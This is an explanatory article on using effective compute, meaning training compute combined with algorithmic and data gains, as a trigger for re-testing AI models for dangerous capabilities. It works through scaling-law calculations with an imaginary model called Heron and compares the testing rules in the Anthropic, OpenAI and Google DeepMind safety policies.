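# Effective compute as a trigger for re-testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

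## Why developers need a rule for when to test again

Effective compute is a single measure that combines the computing power used to train an AI model with the gains from better algorithms and data. Starting in 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, wrote it into their safety policies as a signal that a model had changed enough to need new tests for dangerous capabilities. By mid-2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had replaced it with judgments about measured capability.

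Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could carry out, or seriously help with, severe harm such as building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. A developer compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that thresholds are based on capabilities because these are easier to evaluate than risk, though they are an imperfect proxy for it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit METR, counted twelve companies that had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025. Nine of the policies had capability thresholds, and a different but overlapping set of nine had terms on the timing or frequency of evaluations.

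A threshold protects people only if the developer knows which side of it a model is on, and that knowledge goes out of date.

### What a round of testing takes

Developers have three main ways to test for misuse: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). Automated assessments are sets of questions or tasks that need no human participants, so a developer can repeat them cheaply. In red-teaming, specialists pose as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine.

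Uplift trials come closest to measuring what a capability threshold describes, but they are slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial took eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Four of the 77 participants with AI models finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. Because so few finished, the comparison has little statistical power, and a later pooled analysis was consistent with anything from a quarter fewer successes with AI to 2.6 times as many. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, but the models gave participants no clear advantage in the laboratory. That is a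 good reason not to replace uplift trials with quicker tests. The trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026, so the published results were about models from the previous summer.

Companies work faster and with smaller groups. For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic ran one trial with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. It ran another with ten chemists, seven with access to the model and three with only the internet. Expert panels did the red-teaming. These were the most expensive tests, and all of them used an earlier version of the model than the one released, without its harmlessness safeguards. Anthropic did not compare the two versions directly, but expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar.

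Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a target of about a month for a full assessment. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers typically get days rather than weeks; the evaluation group Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What changes in the meantime

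Heron is an imaginary AI model. Its developer starts with pretraining, the general stage, in which the model learns from a very large dataset by predicting text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training Heron took 10²⁵ FLOP.

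During pretraining, the developer tracks the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Loss tends to fall predictably as training compute increases, and researchers fit a curve, called a scaling law, to this relationship. With a good scaling law, the developer can estimate a larger model's loss before training it.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into a useful assistant through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In February the developer spends three weeks testing Heron and finds it slightly below the threshold for help with biological weapons.

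In April the team fine-tunes Heron again, this time on planning experiments. In June it connects Heron to a search tool and allows it more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. The team has not repeated the pretraining, but a chemist might now find Heron much more helpful than the February testers did. Those testers tried to allow for later improvements through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, scaffolding (software around a model that lets it plan and act) or fine-tuning to draw out what the model can do, but they had only the methods available in February. For this reason, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) treats any measurement of dangerous capability as a lower bound. The gap between what tests measure and what a model can later be made to do has probably widened since that paper. According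 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

In July the developer starts a new pretraining run for Heron 2. At some point between April and the end of that run, the February result stops being good evidence, and the developer has to decide when that happens.

Real schedules are tighter than Heron's. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview is dated April 7, 2026, and its report on Mythos 5 followed in June. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated June 30, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1. A sensible rule would treat Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 differently, because Fable 5.1 advanced the company's capability frontier in several fields and Sonnet 5 did not.

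Frequent testing can take time away from better testing. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to a round of evaluations at least every three months. According to the policy's list of changes, Anthropic later found that this pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) describe the same time pressure in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, since models advance "week to week" while a large study with human subjects can take months. They propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and reserving human trials for spot checks and for cases where the estimate passes a set limit.

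It is common to monitor a number that is easy to measure and use it to decide when to run a more demanding test. A trigger is the condition that obliges a developer to run a new round of evaluations. Without one, the developer has to decide case by case, often just before a launch, when a delay would be most disruptive. Reviewers have begun to check whether developers' policies include a trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Meta's policy does not specify how often to test, either by relative change in effective compute or by time elapsed. Meta committed only to "typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training".

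### The multiplication

Training compute is the obvious measure to use for deciding when to test again, because the developer already knows it. Suppose Heron 2 will use three times as much as Heron did. But over the spring, the developer's researchers have also improved the architecture and obtained cleaner data, so they can now reach any given loss with a third of the training compute. The factor by which these improvements reduce the compute needed, here three, is called a compute multiplier.

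Effective compute counts both changes. It is the training compute that a fixed baseline recipe, here the one behind the first Heron, would need to match the new model's performance:

3 (training compute) × 3 (better recipe) = 9

To match Heron 2 with the old recipe, the developer would need 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine times the compute used to train the first Heron. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) described essentially this measure as roughly the compute it would have taken to train the model with no improvements in technique, which the company planned to track through measures such as loss. The first factor of three comes straight from the developer's records, but finding the second takes experiments and a scaling law.

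In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that between about 2018 and May 2024 the training compute of leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 a year, and post-training gains contributed a further factor of 3. Multiplied together, these factors mean that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year. At that rate it triples in a little under four months and grows by about a third during a month-long assessment. The post-training figure was an informal estimate, and without it the yearly growth is about 12-fold.

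### Trigger, threshold and buffer

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. A trigger describes how much the model has changed since the last test, and carries no verdict on whether it is dangerous. Heron 2 may well set off the trigger and turn out to be harmless. The reverse can happen too, if a new tool carries the old Heron over the threshold while the trigger, which the developer has tied to pretraining, stays quiet. (Anthropic has also called a capability threshold a "trigger", meaning one for stronger safeguards. Here the word refers only to testing.)

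A safety buffer is the margin between a capability threshold and the lower level of capability at which an evaluation must already trigger a warning. Developers need this buffer because they test at intervals, training may continue during testing, and people will find better ways to use the model afterwards.

Suppose Heron's developer tests again at every tripling of effective compute and wants a fivefold buffer. Its evaluations should then trigger an alarm for any model within a factor of five of the threshold in effective compute. In the worst case, Heron fell just short of triggering the alarm in the February test.

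1. Heron 2's effective compute reaches three times Heron's when the new run has used 10²⁵ FLOP. That is only a third of the way through, since each operation now goes three times as far.
2. The developer tests a checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. The alarm goes off, as it should.
3. The threshold, at five times Heron's effective compute, is still ahead. Effective compute can grow by another factor of about 1.7 before the model gets there, which gives the testers time to finish and the developer time to strengthen its safeguards or stop.

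A developer who watched training compute alone would see the tripling only at the end of the run. The developer would then assume that the finished Heron 2, at three times the compute, was safely inside a fivefold buffer, when the model was at nine times the effective compute and well past the threshold. Anthropic was worried about this kind of overshoot in 2023, and its remedy was broadly the same, with a test at every 4x increase in effective compute and a buffer of 6x. The buffer has to be wider than the interval between tests, or a model could pass one test and cross the threshold before the next.

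The example is simpler than practice. Anthropic warned that performance may not rise linearly with compute in the middle of a run, and that a partly trained model lacks the fine-tuning that would show its full ability. A test at the one-third mark could therefore miss a dangerous capability.

It also uses effective compute for two purposes, the second harder than the first. The first is to decide when to test. For that, the figure only needs to rise roughly in step with capability, and a developer who doubts that it does can test more often and accept some unnecessary tests. The second is to decide how wide the buffer must be. That requires knowing how much effective compute must grow between a model failing a warning test and a model being able to help someone cause a catastrophe. The example stipulated that the answer for Heron was five, but no real developer is given that number.

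In October 2024, Anthropic kept the 4x trigger but dropped the fixed 6x buffer, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough to confidently predict the precise buffer it needed. The buffer seems the right one of the two to give up first. But the trigger was also uncertain, since Anthropic said that how to track effective compute was an open research question and left itself room to replace the metric.

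### Three questions about the figure

For effective compute to do either job, different teams must first be able to measure it consistently. Heron's developer got its second factor of three by comparing two recipes on test data it chose itself. Another team using a different test set or baseline might have got a factor of two or five, which would have triggered re-testing at a different point in the run.

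The ninefold figure is also hard for outsiders to check. To confirm it, a regulator would need the details of both recipes and of the experiments that compared them, which are among the things a company least wants to share.

The last question is whether effective compute predicts dangerous capabilities. Heron 2's ninefold increase is based on how well the model predicts text, but the developer is using it to decide when to test whether the model can help with weapons. A model can get much better at predicting text while its ability to help with weapons either barely changes or rises sharply.

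## How an effective-compute figure is calculated

Heron's developer knew that using the new recipe was equivalent to using three times as much training compute with the old one. A real developer finds such a number by running a set of experiments on the old recipe and then doing a little algebra.

### From loss to compute

The developer begins by training several small models with the baseline recipe, each on about ten times as much compute as the one before. Researchers call such a series a scaling ladder. For each model, the developer records the final loss on test text that none of the models saw in training. These numbers are invented for Heron:

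| Training compute (FLOP) | Final loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 3.39 | 1.69 |
| 10²¹ | 2.89 | 1.19 |
| 10²² | 2.55 | 0.85 |
| 10²³ | 2.30 | 0.60 |

The developer then fits a scaling law to the four points:

L(C) = E + k × C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The constant k sets the height of the curve, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls towards the floor. Here E is 1.70, k is about 1,690 and a is 0.15, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 29%. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute used to train Heron, the curve gives a loss 0.30 above the floor.

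Partway through the Heron 2 run, after 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer measures the new model's loss on the same text. It is 1.95, or 0.25 above the floor. To find how much compute the old recipe would have needed to get that far, the developer rearranges the scaling law:

C = (k / (L − E))^(1/a)

Dividing by Heron's compute removes k:

(0.30 / 0.25)^(1/0.15) = 1.2^6.67 ≈ 3.4

The old recipe would have needed 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the checkpoint's performance, so that is the checkpoint's effective compute. Dividing it by the 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP the run actually used gives a compute multiplier of about three.

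Because of the exponent 1/a, a small difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in effective compute. With a = 0.15, reducing the loss above the floor by 1% is equivalent to using about 7% more compute. A fourfold increase in effective compute, the size of Anthropic's trigger, would lower Heron's total loss from 2.00 to 1.94, or about 3%. A small error in the estimated floor can therefore noticeably change the effective-compute figure.

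Developers use this method in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents the same curve with different symbols. It defines compute efficiency as the compute the baseline would need to reach a changed recipe's loss, divided by the compute the changed recipe used. A ratio above 1 is an improvement. The Beam team tested every proposed change to the pretraining recipe on the ladder to see how its compute efficiency changed as the models grew. The team also made its small runs reflect the data limits of the final run. Otherwise, a small run might train only on the best text, and the full run would not have enough of that text.

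A fitted curve is not strictly necessary. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) joins neighbouring points on the ladder with straight lines and reads the baseline's compute off those, extending the nearest line beyond the ends of the ladder. This works between two rungs, but Heron's top rung is at 10²³ FLOP and the answer is more than 300 times higher. A straight extension would miss the flattening of the curve and understate how much compute the old recipe needed. A fitted law allows for the flattening, but it is still an extrapolation over that distance.

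The Heron 2 checkpoint, taken partway through training, looks worse than it is when compared with the ladder models. Developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) towards the end of training, which reduces the loss, and only the ladder models have been through this phase. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranking of two training methods can even reverse during this phase, and concluded that comparisons should wait until the end of training. Heron's developer cannot wait, because the trigger is meant to catch a model during training. The developer can instead copy the checkpoint, lower the copy's learning rate over a short extra run, and then measure the copy.

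### Multipliers for algorithms and for data

The figure of three covers everything that changed between the two recipes. Developers use paired runs, which differ in only one respect, to measure what each change contributed.

For example, a developer may want to measure the gain from a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) after each batch of text. The developer trains one ladder of models with the old optimiser and another with the new one, keeping the data and architecture the same. If the old optimiser needs 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss that the new one reaches with 10²⁰ FLOP, the new optimiser has a compute multiplier of 1.4.

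The comparison is reliable only if the older method is well tuned. Wen and colleagues compared ten newer optimisers with AdamW, the long-standing default, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Papers had often claimed gains of 2x for such optimisers, but correcting AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe was enough to gain up to 2x on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative gained more than 1.4x, and the advantage fell to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues measured these gains in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads, rather than in operations. The best new optimisers also do extra computation at every step. A good implementation can keep this overhead below 10%, but an overhead close to that limit would cancel a 1.1x gain.

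Gains from better data are harder to measure, because loss depends on the text a developer measures it on. A model trained on encyclopedia articles will predict encyclopedia articles well, whatever else it can do. So the developer has to score both models in the pair on the same independent test. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, and found the least compute each newer recipe or dataset needed to match the 2019 score. Six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

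Those multipliers are for multiple-choice questions in English. Patel and Han expect that coding or problem-solving tests would give very different multipliers. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse on their test than the plain web pages of 2019, perhaps because little in it helps with general questions. Its scientific papers and code might be the most important part for a developer concerned that a model could help with weapons or hacking.

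### When multipliers multiply

Multiplying the separate gains together overstates the combined gain when the changes overlap. Suppose the old recipe needs 90 units of compute to reach some loss. With the new optimiser it needs 60, a multiplier of 1.5, and with the new data it needs 45, a multiplier of 2. The product is 3, so a run with both should need 30 units. If it actually takes 36, the real gain is 2.5x. Perhaps part of the optimiser's gain came from handling messy text better, and the new data had less of it.

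Multiplying would have worked if the developer had measured the changes in sequence. The new optimiser reduces the compute needed from 90 to 60, a multiplier of 1.5. Adding the new data then reduces it from 60 to 36, a multiplier of 1.67. The 60 cancels when the two multipliers are multiplied, which leaves 90/36, or 2.5, the multiplier for both changes together.

This overlap is large in practice. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much each contributed. The product of the separate gains was 21.7x over an older type of network, but the measured gain from all of them together was 7.9x. Patel and Han's results show the same pattern. The product of 12.0 and 3.7 is about 44, but when they compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with those of 2025, they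 found that efficiency had grown by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years.

Patel and Han nonetheless describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect accounts for 88% of the variation in their benchmark scores. But gains in benchmark points can add up even when the equivalent compute gains do not multiply, because the baseline may need a lot of extra compute for its first few points and much less for the next few. The 15x is therefore the number to use for effective compute.

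According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the Beam team caught interactions between proposed changes early by periodically combining many of them and training the next-largest model size on the ladder. If the result matched the projection, the team adopted the bundle as a new baseline. Changing the baseline is sensible for research but awkward for a safety policy, because a developer that measures growth since the last round of tests has to link each new baseline back to the one in use at that time. Otherwise, measured growth resets to one with every update.

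Even a carefully measured multiplier may not hold at other scales. If the old and new recipes have the same floor and the same exponent, the multiplier is (k_old / k_new)^(1/a). This does not depend on compute, so the gain is the same at every model size. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports something close to this for a new architecture, with multipliers between 1.13 and 1.29 and no trend across four sizes. If the new recipe's curve is steeper, the gain grows with model size. For this reason, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) writes the multiplier as a function of the loss and reports its best result as 1.55x at 10²⁰ FLOP.

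### Two ways to arrive at the figure

So far, multiplying and matching have given the same figure. Heron 2's developer could multiply the physical compute by three, or measure the loss and solve for the compute the baseline would need to reach it. But people use "effective compute" for both calculations, and the two can give very different figures.

A commenter on an online forum raised this difference in 2024, after Anthropic said that its new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reach the 4x trigger. The commenter pointed out that a developer can use a lot of compute without gaining much capability by training a small model for a very long time. Companies have a good reason to do this, since small models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han estimate that leading models are trained on up to 100 times as much text, relative to their size, as would make the best use of training compute.

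That level, about 20 tokens per parameter, comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and 20N tokens needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. The forum example compares this standard model with two others. The overtrained model has a third of the standard model's parameters and nine times its text, and needs 360N² FLOP. The large model has three times the standard model's parameters and text, and needs 1,080N² FLOP. Compute therefore triples at each step, from standard to overtrained and from overtrained to large. The commenter argued that the first step adds almost nothing and that all the improvement comes with the second.

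Published constants make it possible to check this. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 training runs from a graph in the Chinchilla paper and refitted its scaling law. Their constants differed clearly from the published ones, and they later learned why: the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding had distorted the values in print. Their version treats parameters (N) and tokens (D) separately:

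L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

With 70 billion parameters for the standard model, the results are:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Loss above the floor | Compute the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | N | 20N | 1x | 0.157 | 1x |
| Overtrained | N/3 | 180N | 3x | 0.153 | 1.14x |
| Large | 3N | 60N | 9x | 0.106 | 9x |

The commenter was right. Tripling the compute by overtraining gives a model that the standard recipe could match with 14% more compute than before. The increase is 17% for a model with 30 billion parameters. With the original Chinchilla constants, the standard recipe would need about 2.3 times the original compute, so the result depends heavily on the fit. The next step also triples the physical compute, but it multiplies the compute the standard recipe would need by almost eight. The overtrained model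 has seen 12.6 trillion tokens, far more than any of the runs behind the formula, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. The direction of the result is less doubtful, because the formula gives diminishing returns to more text for a model of fixed size.

A developer that multiplies physical compute by recipe multipliers would record two steps of 3x, each below the 4x trigger. Whether the trigger misses the large model depends on where the count starts. Anthropic measured from the last model that had gone through a comprehensive assessment, not the last model released. If the standard model was the last one tested, the large model is at 9x by either method and the developer has to test it. But if the developer tested the overtrained model in between, for instance because six months had passed, the count restarts from that model. The large model is then at only 3x by multiplication,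 so no test is due, although it is at almost 8x by matched performance.

Another commenter replied that the word "effective" was meant to capture this, since two models with the same predicted performance have the same effective compute, however much compute they used. That is the better definition for a safety trigger, and the Heron calculation uses it. Matching requires a model to measure, but a developer can do the multiplication before a run begins, using the planned compute budget and the results of small experiments. The two methods give the same figure if the developer treats overtraining as a change of recipe and includes its multiplier of 1.14 / 3, or 0.38, in the product.

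### What the two companies wrote down

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set a goal of testing models at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In a footnote, Google DeepMind defines effective compute as a measure of a model's performance that "uses scaling laws to integrate model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress, and compute". This must mean a fitted law of some kind, because compute is already roughly the product of model size and dataset size, and multiplying all three would count the same growth twice. But Google did not name the baseline or the test data, which are both needed to calculate the figure.

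The footnote adds that a 6x increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. If a developer keeps the number of tokens per parameter fixed, a model twice as large also trains on twice as much text, so compute goes up fourfold. Model size therefore grows as the square root of compute, and the square root of 6 is 2.45. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.513 instead of one half, which gives 2.5. The lower end of the range makes sense if part of the 6x comes from a better recipe. If the recipe multiplies effective compute by 1.5, physical compute grows only fourfold and the model only doubles in size. Google noted that there is no direct relationship between effective compute and model size. For example, the overtrained model has slightly more effective compute than the standard model at a third of the size.

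Anthropic defined effective compute more exactly in its 2025 policy. A K-fold increase means that a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks has improved as much as if the company had multiplied the baseline model's training compute by K. The company planned to track this during pretraining by measuring performance on a weighted combination of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science datasets.

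The choice of weights can determine whether a model reaches the trigger. Suppose Heron's loss above the floor is 0.30 on both coding and science text, and the exponent is 0.15 for both. Heron 2 reduces the loss above the floor to 0.24 on coding, a 4.4x increase in effective compute, but only to 0.27 on science, a 2x increase. With equal weights, the average is 0.255, which corresponds to an increase of just under 3x. That falls short of a 4x trigger even though the model has passed 4x in coding. Coding would need almost 90% of the weight for the combined figure to reach the trigger. A separate count for each field would avoid this, but an average is steadier, since the loss on one narrow dataset can change for reasons that have little to do with the threat.

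The same policy also uses effective compute in a way that hardly needs a scaling law. If Anthropic found that a model required stronger security than the company had in place, it would not train another model of "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute. To apply the 1x threshold, a developer only has to check whether the new model's loss on the chosen data is as low as the old one's. The exponent, the floor and the extrapolation matter only when the developer wants to know how much better one model is than another.

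Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic used the other method, multiplying several factors to estimate that effective compute grows 35-fold a year. One of those factors covers gains made after pretraining, which the trigger's definition leaves out. Anthropic based a capability threshold on this estimate. A model would cross it by speeding up AI development enough to fit two average years of growth, about 1,000-fold, into one. The trigger and the threshold therefore used "effective compute" for quantities that were not directly comparable.

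### Where the idea came from

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020) set out to measure progress in algorithms separately from progress in hardware. They used AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, as their standard, and counted the operations needed to train later designs to the same accuracy. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations, which means that efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Reaching AlexNet's accuracy took little compute by then, so they could train every model to that level and count the operations directly instead of extrapolating.

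The best design needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass, which gives the 44x reduction in compute (22 × 2 = 44). Multiplying these two factors is always valid because total compute is passes times operations per pass, so they cannot overlap in the way that gains from an optimiser and a dataset can.

Hernandez and Brown then estimated how much effective compute had grown for the largest experiments. They defined this growth as how far someone would have had to scale up 2012 models, with more data and some tuning but no new ideas, to reach the capabilities of 2018. Physical compute had grown 300,000-fold by 2018 and efficiency 25-fold, so they multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase. The 25-fold figure came from image models at AlexNet's level of accuracy, but they applied it to the largest systems of 2018, which played games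 and processed language. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest. They also thought 25-fold was probably too low, partly because they had found a 61-fold gain in machine translation over three years.

Nobody can afford to train an old design until it matches the newest and largest models. Hernandez and Brown suggested extending the old design's scaling law instead, and Heron's developer does this. Other researchers used statistics on published models. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that better algorithms doubled effective compute for image recognition about every nine months, with a range from under four months to more than two years.

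Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the approach to text. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from the Chinchilla formula, with its separate terms for parameters and data. Then they let each parameter and each token count for more with every passing year:

N_eff = N × exp(α′ × years) and D_eff = D × exp(β′ × years)

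Here α′ and β′ are the yearly rates at which parameters and data become more productive. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff, and better methods increase it at a yearly rate of α′ + β′. The best-fitting rates imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means better methods multiplied effective compute by about 2.7 per year, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

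Anthropic cited this research for its policy's figure of 2.8x a year, which is equivalent to a halving time of eight months. The figure is an average over a whole field and more than a decade. Ho and colleagues warned that their model is not reliable for short periods or specific innovations, which are what a developer needs to know about when deciding whether to stop and test a model. The average can help set the size of a trigger, but the developer needs its own ladder to tell when a model has reached it.

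### How fast efficiency is growing now

More recent estimates disagree widely. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the historical efficiency gain from its parts and could account for about 2.1x a year, extrapolating from very small models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed many models on a single capability index and found faster efficiency growth than earlier studies, though broadly in line with them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compared Ho and colleagues' estimate for training with the fall in the price of running open models that reach a fixed benchmark score. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, that price fell about threefold a year, close to the training estimate.

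Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 study, is the best summary of the disagreement. Ho's best guess for efficiency gains across all training, including post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. Ho acknowledges that this looks odd. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the later model would be about a million times as efficient, but their designs do not differ nearly that much. Ho favours the explanation that much of the gain came from better data, and that a few innovations produced larger gains as training runs grew.

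*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate in the range. It looks at models that set a record for the least training compute used to reach a given score. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho points out that the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, and that distillation does not help a developer surpass the best existing model. The 60× figure may be a fair guide to how quickly rivals can copy a dangerous capability, but it overstates how quickly the leading developer's effective compute grows.

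The last column below shows what each estimate would mean for a 4x trigger if a developer kept its training compute constant and improved only its methods.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Months to reach 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1x | 22 |
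| Ho and colleagues | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 17 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10x | 7 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Cheapest model to reach a given score | 60x | 4 |

The low figures are probably too low for a leading company. Patel and Han used no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, a millionth of the compute used to train Heron, and left out synthetic data and newly collected text. If 10x is more accurate, better methods would require a developer to retest within about seven months, even if its training runs didn't grow.

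## The case for using effective compute as the trigger

Anthropic (2023) treated possessing a dangerous model as a risk in itself, separate from the risk of releasing one, because a thief could misuse a model that its developer never meant to release. Its policy therefore covered training as well as launches. Such a policy needs a trigger that works during pretraining, when there is no finished assistant to test and a serious evaluation would probably require fine-tuning the model first, and Anthropic chose effective compute. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Anthropic described the plan as testing for dangerous capabilities "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve".

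### What the figure offers during a run

Effective compute takes little extra work to measure. Research teams already build scaling ladders to compare recipes, and anyone running a large pretraining job already watches the loss. A reading partway through the Heron 2 run takes only a short extra run on a copy of the checkpoint and a little algebra. The developer could do this every week, which would be impossible with an eight-week laboratory trial.

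The developer can also work out in advance when the trigger will go off. Suppose the Heron 2 run takes 90 days at a steady speed. It ends at nine times Heron's effective compute, so it gains one Heron's worth every ten days. It reaches 1x on day 10, 4x on day 40 and 6x on day 60. These dates are only as accurate as the multiplier of three used to calculate them, but they let the developer book biologists and red-teamers for day 40 before the run begins. Anthropic similarly planned to forecast each new model's capabilities before its training run, including how likely the model was to need the next level of safeguards.

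Anthropic's 2023 policy used the word "scaling" for any broad increase in capability, whether it came from more compute or from better algorithms, so a trigger based on training compute alone would have missed the gains from better algorithms. A footnote in the July 2026 version of the policy gives figures of a 3x yearly increase in compute and a 3x yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency, for a 9x "effective scaleup". At those rates, a developer who tests at every 4x increase in training compute waits about 15 months between tests, while effective compute grows 16-fold.

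The last advantage is that a developer who states both the testing interval and the safety buffer in effective compute can check one against the other. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for its evaluations to trigger a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the threshold, and to test at every 4x increase. In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering the warning at one test and has four times as much effective compute by the next. It is then at about two-thirds of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold, so effective compute can grow by another half before the model crosses it. Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely during testing.

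In the Heron 2 run, that remaining half is the 20 days between day 40 and day 60. Anthropic later set itself a target of about a month for a full assessment, so 20 days would be too short, and Heron's developer would have to slow or pause the run. The developer can work this out with simple arithmetic before buying any chips. It couldn't do so if the interval were set in months and the buffer in benchmark points.

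This case assumes that a given increase in effective compute brings a roughly predictable increase in dangerous capability. That was known to be an assumption when the rules were written, and the rules pair the effective compute figure with other conditions.

### The rules as the companies wrote them

Anthropic published the first rule in September 2023. The company said it would test for the capabilities of the next safety level "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

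OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later. In it, OpenAI promised to test often enough to detect any non-trivial change in capability before, during and after a training run. A ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough" would call for a new round of tests.

Google DeepMind followed on May 17, 2024, announcing its policy in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). In the framework itself, Google wrote that it was aiming to evaluate its models "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress".

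In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote its rule. The company would now start with a preliminary assessment, to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have gone through a comprehensive assessment. A model counted as notably more capable if it met at least one of two conditions:

1. It was "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which Anthropic defined as 4x or more in effective compute.
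2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of those improvements. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Models below the standard needed no further testing. Anthropic kept this rule through its 2025 revisions, until it replaced the policy in February 2026.

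| Policy | Growth in effective compute | Other condition | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | Every three months | 6x |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x | A major algorithmic breakthrough | None |
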